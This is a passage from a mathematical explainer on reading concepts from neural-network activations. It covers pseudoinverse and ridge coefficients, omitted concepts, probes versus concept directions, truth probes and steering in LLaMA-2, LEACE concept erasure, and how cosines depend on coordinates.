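| 0.87 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 |

With a longer list, $\rho^2$ becomes $R^2$, the share of a direction's squared length that lies in the span of the other listed directions. Statisticians call $1/(1-R^2)$ the variance inflation factor. Adding directions to the list never lowers $R^2$. *Two seemingly paradoxical results in linear models* (2019) describes the corresponding trade-off in regression, where adding variables reduces the systematic error of an estimate but increases its variance.

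The pseudoinverse can correct a large projection error without amplifying noise much. For the eleven concepts with cosines of 0.3, projection can be off by 3, but the pseudoinverse multiplies the noise variance by only 1.3. It amplifies noise much more when two concept directions are nearly identical.

For two concepts, it is possible to work out when the correction is worth it. Suppose A is present at strength $a$ and a researcher wants to measure B. The projection onto B has a systematic error of $\rho a$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The coefficient has no systematic error, but its noise has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$. Comparing the average squared errors, the coefficient is more accurate when

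$$|a| > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

A hundred unrelated concepts at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions produce a spread $\sigma$ of about 0.16. The correction is then worthwhile only if A is stronger than about 0.26 when the cosine is 0.8, 0.5 when it is 0.95, and 1.1 when it is 0.99. At 0.99, with A at full strength, the typical error is around 1 with either method, so neither reading of B is much use for a single activation. For averages over many inputs that all contain A, the correction becomes worthwhile at much lower strengths of A, because averaging reduces the random noise.

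### Concepts missing from the list

Noise of this kind has no preferred direction. An omitted concept does, and it can do much more damage. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.95, and the activation contains neither of them. It consists of one unlisted concept at strength 1, whose direction has a cosine of 0.6 with A and 0.4 with B. The projection scores are 0.6 and 0.4, both wrong. The pseudoinverse gives

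$$c_A = \frac{0.6 - 0.95 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 2.26 \qquad\qquad c_B = \frac{0.4 - 0.95 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx -1.74$$

Someone reading these numbers would conclude that A is very strongly present and B is strongly reversed. The fit would not look suspicious, because the two directions together account for 66% of the activation's squared length.

The large coefficients arise because the pseudoinverse divides the sum of the two scores by 1.95 but their difference by 0.05. A difference of 0.2 between the scores becomes a difference of 4 between the coefficients. If the unlisted concept had a cosine of 0.5 with both A and B, each coefficient would be about 0.26, closer to the truth than the projection scores of 0.5. So an unlisted concept can cause large errors when it lies even slightly closer to one of two near-parallel directions than to the other, and a researcher has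 no obvious way to rule that out.

The general rule is Cochran's formula, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents as a result of pure linear algebra. In regression, it gives the effect of leaving out a variable. For activations, a concept's coefficient from the short list equals its coefficient from the full list plus an error. The error is the omitted concept's strength times the amount of the listed concept's direction in the best approximation of the omitted direction. For A in this example, that amount is 2.26, so if A were also present at strength 1, its coefficient would be 3.26.

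One possible warning sign is a large share of the activation that the listed concepts fail to explain. Rane and colleagues report a similar measure, the unexplained variance of a layer across a dataset, for every network they audit. They note that a large value may mean that the list lacks an important concept, or that the network encodes a listed concept in a way no linear method can capture. For a single activation and a short list, this warning is weak, because a few directions will usually leave most of a 4,096-entry activation unexplained, and much of the unexplained part may not affect the coefficients. For example, an omitted concept at right angles to every listed direction raises the unexplained share without changing any coefficient. A more direct test is to add plausible candidates to the list and see whether the coefficients change, though this also adds noise.

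### More directions than the space can separate

If a list has more directions than the space has dimensions, or if some direction is a combination of others, $G$ has no inverse. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the activation equally well. Of these best-fitting sets, the pseudoinverse returns the one with the smallest norm, which here means the smallest sum of squared coefficients (*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, 2026).

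Suppose a list contains the same direction twice, as "kind" and as "caring", and the activation contains it at strength 1. The coefficients could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. The minimum-norm answer is 0.5 for each, or a third each if there were three copies. If the researcher forgets to rescale "caring" from length 2, its share of the activation rises from 50% to 80%, even though the activation is the same.

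The tie-break also does not remove the cross-talk that superposition creates. In the triangle of directions 120 degrees apart, an activation containing only A has projection scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients leaves the weighted sum of the directions unchanged, and every exact solution has the form $(1+t,\ t,\ t)$. The sum of squares is smallest at $t = -1/3$, which gives 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, the projection scores multiplied by two thirds.

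When $n$ directions are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the minimum-norm coefficients are the projection scores multiplied by $d/n$. For 100,000 such directions in 4,096 dimensions, the factor is about 0.04. The signal and the cross-talk shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of the concepts stays the same and the pseudoinverse doesn't reduce the cross-talk relative to the signal.

Other rules for choosing among the exact solutions can give different answers. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Choosing the exact solution with the smallest such sum gives 1, 0 and 0 for the triangle, which is right. But when A and B are both present, the same rule gives 0, 0 and −1, because −1 of C is the same vector as A plus B. Ruling out negative strengths fixes this case,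 but it would not suit a concept such as warmth, which can run in both directions. Rane and colleagues face a similar choice when concepts share variance across a dataset, and they assign the shared part to the strongest contributor. All of these conventions can be sensible, but they rest on assumptions about how concepts occur, which we cannot confirm from the activation alone.

### Ridge regression

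Near-parallel directions do have a unique least-squares answer, but it is unstable. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970, makes it more stable by adding a penalty on large coefficients:

$$c_{\lambda} = (V^{\top}V + \lambda I)^{-1}V^{\top}h$$

For any $\lambda$ above zero, the matrix in brackets has an inverse even if the directions are dependent. *Mathematics of Data Science* shows that ridge shrinks each perpendicular component of the solution by the factor $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the corresponding singular value of $V$. For two directions with a cosine of 0.95, $s^2$ is 1.95 for the sum of the concepts and 0.05 for their difference. With $\lambda = 0.1$, ridge keeps 95% of the sum and a third of the difference. The noise variance of a coefficient falls from 10.3 times that of a projection to 1.3 times. The systematic errors are mixed:

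| Activation | Projection (A, B) | Pseudoinverse (A, B) | Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1, 0.95 | 1, 0 | 0.64, 0.31 |
| One unlisted concept | 0.6, 0.4 | 2.26, −1.74 | 0.91, −0.42 |

The false coefficients in the bottom row shrink by more than half, but the top row is worse than with the pseudoinverse because ridge understates A and gives 0.31 to an absent concept. As $\lambda$ increases, the coefficients approach the projection scores divided by $\lambda$, which retain all of the original cross-talk. Reducing $\lambda$ toward zero recovers the pseudoinverse solution, including the minimum-norm coefficients when the directions are dependent, as an appendix to *Generalized Jacobi identities and ball-box theorem for horizontally regular vector fields* (2012) explains.

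Ridge therefore has its own conventions. It also splits credit equally among identical predictors, according to *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, which compares methods for predicting traits from genetic markers. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that rescaling the variables changes the answer, so analysts usually standardise them first.

The choice of $\lambda$ also matters. Assuming that the noise and the concept strengths both follow bell curves centred on zero, *Mathematics of Data Science* derives a natural value, the variance of the noise divided by the expected variance of the strengths. With the noise from 100 unrelated concepts in 4,096 dimensions and typical strengths of 0.5, this is about 0.1. But the strengths of sparse concepts don't follow a bell curve, since most are exactly zero most of the time, and an omitted concept is not random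 noise.

### Two identities, one fit

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, give a practical example of a fit that uses two collinear directions. Their vectors describe survey answers instead of activations, but the algebra is the same. They asked eight language models to predict how members of American demographic groups would answer Pew Research Center survey questions. For each group and question, the error vector $e$ lists the simulated share of each answer minus the real share.

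They wanted to know whether a model asked to simulate, say, Black Republicans takes both identities into account. They fitted the error for the combined group with the errors for the two separate groups:

$$e_{AB} \approx \alpha\, e_A + \beta\, e_B$$

Two values near 1 would mean that the model's characteristic mistakes about both identities carry over to the combination. One value near 1 and the other near 0 would mean that the model behaves as if the prompt had mentioned only one identity. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran a similar fit on real respondents, using each group's difference from the whole population, both median values were 0.95.

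The analysis excluded cases in which the cosine between the two error vectors had a magnitude above 0.95, about 6% of the total, because the separate coefficients mean little there. It grouped the remaining cases for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, by amount of overlap. The median sum $\alpha + \beta$ was 1.02 in every group. The larger coefficient's median share of the sum was 0.82 when the cosine was between −0.3 and 0.3, and 0.94 when its magnitude was between 0.7 and 0.95.

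We would expect this pattern from the Gram matrix. For a positive cosine $\rho$, the noise variance is proportional to $1/(1+\rho)$ for the sum of two coefficients and to $1/(1-\rho)$ for their difference. At $\rho = 0.95$, the difference is 39 times as noisy as the sum. Noise alone can therefore make the split between the coefficients look uneven while their sum stays stable. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge this and base their argument on the least collinear pairs, where the inflation factor is at most 1.1 and the split is still very uneven.

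The fit also has no separate term for a large component shared by the models' errors for all groups, which is the error they make when simulating the average American. The error for an unrelated demographic trait had a median cosine of 0.84 with the combined group's error, which fell to 0.28 after Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtracted the shared component. Suppose a model combined two identities perfectly, and the parts of the errors specific to each identity were equally long and at right angles. The combined error would contain the shared component once, while $e_A + e_B$ contains it twice. A least-squares fit without a separate term for that component would then give coefficients that sum to $2/(1+\rho)$. That is 1.03 at a cosine of 0.95, so a sum near 1 gives almost no information about nearly parallel pairs. At a cosine of 0.3 or less, the sum would be at least 1.54.

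The observed 1.02 in the least collinear group is well below this, which is fairly strong evidence that the model really was neglecting one identity. In a separate comparison, Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether one identity's error or the sum of both better matched the direction of the combined error, and reached the same conclusion after correcting the sum for the shared component.

### Features that do not add up

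Every calculation so far has assumed the additive model, in which the activation equals the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. In *The features a model thinks in*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that this model may be false even when a simple projection reads every feature correctly. He distinguishes it from two assumptions it is easily confused with, that each feature is a single number and that a projection approximately recovers that number from the activation. The additive model does not follow from these two assumptions.

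His counterexample is a language model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same space, and each animal's direction is a combination of them. Some of the model's circuits (small parts of its computation) read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read furriness to predict trouble for people with allergies, or read size in sentences about houses and economies. The model therefore uses 1,050 features, and all of them can be read by projection with modest interference, typically about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14.

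An elephant's activation can be written as the elephant direction at strength 1, or as a sum of fifty attribute directions at the values that elephants have. Adding both descriptions gives twice the activation, so the 1,050 feature values cannot all be coefficients in one sum. Halving them fixes the total, but then the coefficients no longer match the values that the circuits read. A diagram of the model based on the halved values would show the elephant circuit taking half its input from "elephant" and half from the fifty attributes, which Bushnaq considers worse than using either description alone.

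The pseudoinverse has this problem. If the list contains "elephant" and the fifty attributes, and the attributes are at right angles, the minimum-norm rule returns exactly the halved values. If the list also includes all 1,000 animals, spread evenly, the elephant coefficient falls to 1/21, or about 0.05, although the elephant circuit reads 1. The pseudoinverse can also mislead when the list is short and its directions are independent. Suppose the list contains only "elephant" and "large", which have a cosine of 0.4. For an ordinary elephant, the pseudoinverse gives "elephant" 1 and "large" 0, but elephants are large, and the circuits that use size read 0.4. The projection scores match what the model uses, while the pseudoinverse removes the real 0.4 for "large" as if it were cross-talk.

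Several commenters objected that such a model has no real concept of an elephant. If an elephant is only a bundle of attributes, the attributes are the basic units, and the model cannot tell an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. A model with a proper elephant concept would need a separate label direction to represent a tiny, pink, furry elephant. Bushnaq accepts that an animal in his example always comes with attributes. He replies that the model can still add "tiny" to "elephant" with little interference, and that the elephant direction is special because particular circuits read it. Someone who described those circuits only in terms of attributes would see fifty connections where one would be enough, and would probably not recognise the circuits.

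Another objection was that if further training taught a model a new attribute of elephants, new circuits might read a slightly different elephant direction from the one the old circuits still used. The old and new circuits would then no longer share a concept. Bushnaq answers that this could happen in any model whose directions shift during training.

The counterexample shows that a model's features can all be linearly readable without summing to the activation. Bushnaq expects this to be common in real networks, because he sees little reason for a model's many circuits to share one set of directions, but he calls this a guess. The commenters' label directions may well exist for some concepts and not for others.

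If he is right even some of the time, coefficients that fit the activation perfectly may still not be the quantities the network computes with, whether they come from least squares, ridge, the lasso or a learned dictionary. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises the related worry that decomposing activations in isolation tends to find features that explain the statistics of the activations instead of the features the model uses in its computations.

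Bushnaq proposes starting from the computation instead, by splitting the model's weights into simple circuits and then seeing which directions each circuit reads and writes. In his example, this would reveal both the animals and the attributes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) develops a method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and tries it on a toy model of superposition. The components it looks for exclude directions in which no activations occur and directions that have no effect on later computation. A list of concept directions chosen by a researcher could include either kind.

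## Why does the best detector of a concept not point along the concept?

In the two-concept example, the dual vector that measured B correctly pointed 53 degrees away from B's own direction. A trained probe tilts similarly, even without being given a list of competing concepts, because its weights usually cancel part of the other variation in the activations. The direction that best detects a concept therefore generally differs from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Neuroscientists encountered this problem in brain recordings, and their vocabulary applies to neural networks almost unchanged.

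### Patterns and filters

A brain recording has many channels, such as scalp electrodes, and each picks up a mixture of several processes. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish the pattern of a process from its filter. The pattern lists how strongly the process shows up in each channel, so it corresponds to a concept direction. The filter lists the weights that best extract the process from the channels, so it corresponds to a probe. They warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

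In their simplest example, channel 1 records a signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is $(1, -1)$, with equally large weights on both channels. The pattern is $(1, 0)$ because the signal appears only in channel 1.

Their main example replaces the heartbeat with random variation. Two classes of recording, for instance imagined movements of the left and the right hand, have these means and this covariance within each class:

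$$\mu_{\pm} = (\pm 1.5,\ 0) \qquad\qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

Channel 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so it cannot tell them apart on its own. Yet the optimal filter is proportional to $(1, 2)$, which puts twice as much weight on channel 2 as on channel 1.

To see why, consider the score $x_1 + t x_2$ for some weight $t$. The gap between the two classes' average scores is 3 whatever $t$ is, since channel 2 adds nothing to it. The variance of the score within a class is

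$$1.02 - 0.60\,t + 0.15\,t^2$$

which is smallest at $t = 2$, where it equals 0.42. The noise in the two channels tends to have opposite signs, so adding channel 2 cancels much of the noise in channel 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, the error rate of the best classifier falls from about 7% with channel 1 alone to about 1% with both.

The general formula for this filter is $w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means. Statisticians call the method linear discriminant analysis. Here $\Delta\mu$ is $(3, 0)$, and the filter points 63 degrees away from it.

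Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from filters back to patterns:

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_s^{-1}$$

The columns of $W$ are the filters, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data, $\Sigma_s$ is the covariance of the scores that the filters extract, and the columns of $A$ are the patterns. With a single filter, $\Sigma_s$ is just a number, so the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$. In the example, the gap between the classes adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the overall variance of channel 1, and the calculation is

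$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is proportional to $(1, 0)$, which correctly shows that the class affects only channel 1.

The formula requires that no extracted score be a combination of the others and that whatever the patterns leave unexplained be uncorrelated with the scores. The patterns are then unique, but they describe the scores the filters extract. If a probe detects its concept badly, its pattern will also be wrong, so Haufe and colleagues suggest checking a probe's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

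For linear discriminant analysis and ordinary least squares, the recovered pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the label. With two classes, training such a probe and converting it to a pattern therefore gives the same direction as subtracting one class mean from the other. This equivalence is only approximate for logistic regression and for probes with a penalty on large weights.

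Such penalties don't turn a filter into a pattern either. In a simulation with 64 channels and a strong distractor, the weights from plain logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Two kinds of penalty raised the correlation to 0.65 and 0.76, but the filters still had large weights in a corner of the recording grid that contained no signal. The patterns calculated from the same weights had correlations of at least 0.96 with the true pattern.

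### Suppressor variables

Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, which means that it is statistically independent of the target but improves the prediction when combined with a feature that mixes it with the target. Suppose that the signal is either 1 or −1 and that channel 1 reads 1. Then the signal is 1 if channel 2 shows a heartbeat of 0, and −1 if it shows a heartbeat of 2. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) contrasts suppressors with confounders, which influence both the target and another feature and so make them correlate. A watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class can act as a confounder.

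Wilming and colleagues worked out how much importance several popular explanation methods give each channel in a two-channel problem like the one above. A model's gradient, the loss of accuracy after deleting a feature and the loss after shuffling it all assign importance to the suppressor, channel 2, but the pattern assigns it none. The classifier does rely on channel 2 and would make more errors without it, so the first three methods are mistaken only if their scores are taken to mean that channel 2 contains the concept.

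In an extreme case, the filter's direction depends only on the distractor. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017) uses a signal along $(1, 0)$ and a distractor along $(1, 1)$, with no other noise. The filter must be perpendicular to the distractor to cancel it, so it is $(1, -1)$. Rotating the distractor rotates the filter, while rotating the signal changes only the filter's length or sign. With noise or more dimensions, the filter's direction also depends on the signal, but we still can't tell from the weight vector alone which part is signal and which part cancels the distractor.

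The same problem seems to arise inside deep networks. In VGG16, an image classifier, Kindermans and colleagues found that a direction learned from the data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's own weight vector did.

### Truth in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark applied this reasoning to language models in 2023, using Meta's LLaMA-2 family. They imagined a model with a truth direction $v_t$ and a direction $v_f$ for some other feature. The two directions overlap, but the feature varies independently of whether a statement is true.

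The difference of means recovers $v_t$ in this case because the other feature is equally common in both classes and cancels out. Logistic regression does not recover $v_t$. When a plane can separate the two classes perfectly, the regression's weights converge to the direction with the widest gap between the classes. This direction tilts away from $v_f$ to reduce interference from the other feature.

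The size of the tilt is easy to calculate for linear discriminant analysis. Suppose the other feature has variance $s^2$ within each class, the rest of the activation is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ along every axis, and the two directions have length 1 and cosine $\rho$. The filter is then

$$w \propto v_t - \kappa\rho\,v_f \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the competing feature never varies, $\kappa = 0$ and the filter points along the truth direction. When the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, the filter is 19 degrees from the truth direction if the feature varies as much as the noise, and 46 degrees from it if the feature's variance is nine times larger. As the variance grows further, the filter approaches the dual vector, which is 53 degrees from the truth direction. A trained detector therefore lies between the concept direction and the dual vector, depending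 on how much the competing feature varies in the training examples.

Marks and Tegmark call their alternative the mass-mean probe. The simple version takes the inner product of an activation with the difference of means and converts it to a probability. The corrected version uses

$$p(h) = \sigma\!\left(\Delta\mu^{\top}\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\,h\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the function that maps numbers to probabilities. The weights are those of linear discriminant analysis. Geometrically, the correction stretches the space until the activations vary equally in all directions, an operation called whitening, and then projects onto the stretched difference of means. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data.

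The advantage over logistic regression is having separate vectors for the candidate truth direction, $\Delta\mu$, and the detector, $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$. Marks and Tegmark used the $\Sigma_W^{-1}$ correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements. The covariance matrix describes the interference in one dataset, and statements on another topic may have different interfering features.

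*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) describes the same split between concept direction and detector, using pairs of statements that differ only in their truth value. Ideally, the step from the false statement to the true one always follows the truth direction, though its length can vary. The detector must instead be perpendicular to the boundary between the true and false statements. When a second feature overlaps with truth, it shears the cloud of activations, which tilts the boundary but doesn't change the direction of the steps between paired statements.

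### The intervention test

Given this geometry, adding the difference of means to a model's activations should change its behaviour more effectively than adding the vector from a logistic-regression probe. To test this, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 a prompt with one Spanish-to-English translation labelled false, another labelled true and a third without a label. They added a probe's vector to the activations at the end of the third statement, in layers that earlier experiments had shown to affect the answer. They measured how much more probability the model gave to "TRUE" than to "FALSE".

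If $D$ is the average of that difference, the normalised indirect effect for turning false statements into true ones is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{false, pushed}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means adding the vector changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones. The figures below are for this change. Subtracting the vector from true statements tests the opposite one. Most of the probes came from statements on unrelated topics, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger.

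| Training text | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

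In the model with 13 billion parameters, the difference of means was far more effective than logistic regression. The contrast was weaker in the 70-billion model, and the "cities" result was reversed for turning true statements into false ones, where logistic regression scored 0.99 and the difference of means scored 0.89. The probes trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not reveal these differences.

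Part of the gap at 13B may come from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the vectors. They chose each vector's length so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same probe score as the average true one. If a probe is at an angle $\varphi$ to the difference of means, its vector is only $\cos\varphi$ times as long as that difference, and adding it covers only $\cos^2\varphi$ of the distance between the means. At 63 degrees, that is one fifth. So the logistic-regression vectors were probably too short as well as badly aimed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

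The bottom row of the table is also evidence against the idea that a strong effect identifies a truth direction. The probes in that row were trained on non-factual text ending in a word to which the model assigned either a very high or a low probability. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, but the difference of means still had an effect of 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements.

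### Detecting and steering at a fixed cost

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed the difference in push size by comparing directions at the same side effect. They measured the side effect as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. Instead of comparing two fixed vectors, they tested a continuous family:

$$w_{\lambda} \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

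This applies the ridge idea from the previous section to a covariance matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means, and a small one lets the detector cancel more interference. In practice, $\lambda$ must be positive because a layer usually has more dimensions than the researcher has examples, so $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse.

They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, and measured detection by the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. For all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best when $\lambda$ was close to $\tau$, the average variance per dimension within a class. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 there, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Projecting onto a good description of the concept can therefore be a poor way to detect it. Steering worked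 best much closer to the difference of means, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times $\tau$.

For truthfulness, the best detector changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, it did about as well as the difference of means, and a vector between the two was 27–56% more effective. Much of that gain disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text to find the directions and to steer. The order of the two optima was more stable, holding in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This is good evidence for detecting with a regularised filter and intervening with something near the difference of means, but weaker evidence for any particular compromise between them.

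Filters and patterns are also different kinds of mathematical object, so researchers have to convert them differently when moving them from one model to another. Suppose a matrix $M$ converts activations of model A into approximate activations of model B. A steering vector is a displacement, so multiplying it by $M$ gives the steering vector for B. A probe is a rule for turning activations into scores, so using A's probe in B means converting B's activations back to A and scoring them there. This is equivalent to multiplying the probe's weight vector by the transpose of the matrix for the reverse conversion.

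Sadeghi and Becker fitted these matrices on neutral text and moved each vector by its own rule. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The transferred differences of means had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 pairs. Some of that loss may come from the matrices, which fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text.

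### Erasing a concept

Researchers sometimes want to delete a concept from the activations, for example to stop a classifier from using gender or to see how a model behaves without certain information. Training a good probe and projecting out its direction fails badly at this in the two-channel example.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. A linear classifier's average error can't be lower than it would be if each example were replaced by the average of its class. If those averages are equal, the replaced examples are identical, so the classifier can't do better than a constant guess. Linear erasure must therefore reduce the difference of means to zero, and removing the filter generally doesn't do that.

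The method the paper introduces, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, meets this condition while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \bar h)}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu \qquad\qquad w = \Sigma_h^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation and $\Sigma_h$ is the overall covariance. LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. The table applies three kinds of erasure to the two-channel example and gives the accuracy of the best new linear classifier afterwards.

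| Operation | Best linear accuracy afterwards | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0 |
| Project out the filter | 90% | 0.53 |
| Project out the difference of means | 50% | 3.27 |
| LEACE | 50% | 2.67 |

After a researcher projects out the filter, the class means are still 2.7 apart, compared with 3 before, and a newly trained probe easily tells the classes apart. The removal can look successful because the old probe now gives every input the same score. Projecting out the difference of means works, but it changes the data more than necessary because it deletes everything in channel 1, including noise that LEACE can leave in place. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that projecting out the steering vector is equivalent to LEACE when the activations average zero and have equal, uncorrelated variation along every axis.

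*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear classifiers may still recover a concept after linear erasure, and that a linear score can still be informative about ranking even when its average is the same with and without the concept. Suppose a score is always 0 when the concept is absent, and when the concept is present the score is 9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but an example with the concept scores lower than one without it 90% of the time, so anyone who ranks examples by this score can still tell the classes apart.

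### When the difference of means is wrong too

Everything said in favour of the difference of means assumed that the other feature was uncorrelated with the label. If the feature is stronger by $\delta$ on average in true statements than in false ones, the estimate becomes $\Delta\mu = v_t + \delta v_f$, as the "beard" direction did when it absorbed part of "necktie". The response of its score to the feature is

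$$v_f \cdot \Delta\mu = \rho + \delta$$

so the cross-talk from overlapping directions and the cross-talk from co-occurrence simply add up. Take a cosine of 0.8 and $\delta = 0.5$. One unit of the other feature then raises the difference-of-means score by 93% as much as one unit of truth does.

The filter multiplies the response by $1-\kappa$, whatever its source. If the feature's variance within each class is nine times that of the noise, one unit of the feature raises the filter's score only 28% as much as one unit of truth does. The filter offers no such protection when the feature varies almost entirely with the label, because the feature then looks like part of the concept. Converting the filter back into a pattern doesn't help, since that returns the contaminated difference of means. LEACE is also affected, because equalising the averages removes the part of the other feature that varies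 with the label.

Truth probes have had this problem with negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen something similar in LLaMA-2 and suggested that early layers might represent a close association between two words, such as "Beijing" and "China". That association accompanies truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones.

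More elaborate probes are unlikely to fix this. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B, all four types did better than chance on every topic, though that is a low bar. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onward, the type of probe made a negligible difference, so the results depended mainly on the model.

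Changing the training data can help more, because a feature that goes with truth in half of the statements and with falsehood in the other half cancels out of the difference of means. Adding negated statements to the "cities" data raised the effect of the difference of means from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13-billion model. But adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" data lowered the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probes more accurate, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. The researcher also has to know which feature to balance. Haufe and colleagues note that analysing brain recordings cannot distinguish processes that naturally occur together from those that coincide only because of the experiment's design.

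## Does the angle between two directions show how related the concepts are?

The steering vectors for two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. These cosines alone are weak evidence that Gemma represents the two kinds as nearly the same thing and Llama represents them separately, though that may be true. An angle depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its activations and on what the researcher subtracted before measuring it.

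### One network, many angles

Suppose the next layer computes $Wh$. Replace every activation $h$ with $Dh$, where $D$ is any invertible matrix, and replace $W$ with $WD^{-1}$. Then

$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh$$

so nothing downstream changes. Each concept direction $v$ becomes $Dv$, however, and the angles between directions can become almost anything. The table applies four such changes to the two directions with a cosine of 0.8.

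| Change of coordinates | Direction A | Direction B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Divide the second coordinate by 3 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.97 |
| Multiply the second coordinate by 3 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 1.8) | 0.41 |
| Subtract 4/3 of the second from the first | (1, 0) | (0, 0.6) | 0 |
| Subtract twice the second from the first | (1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.6) | −0.55 |

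An activation that contains only A scores 0.8 on B in the first row and −0.55 in the last. The pseudoinverse coefficients are 1 and 0 in every row, because the amounts in a sum of directions don't depend on the coordinates. If the activation also has a remainder outside that sum, the coefficients can change, because least squares finds the closest fit and closeness depends on the coordinates.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied changes of this kind to two small image classifiers. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by an average of 0.13 in the classifier for handwritten digits and 0.05 in the one for colour photographs. When the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37% of the photographs got a new nearest neighbour. Because Cain chose these distortions, the results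 show that such shifts are possible but don't measure how distorted a trained network's coordinates are.

Some networks leave less freedom than this. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues read each feature with the same matrix that stored it, so overlap causes interference that the network has to deal with. Cain notes that normalisation layers and the way transformers add each layer's output to a running total may also restrict this freedom.

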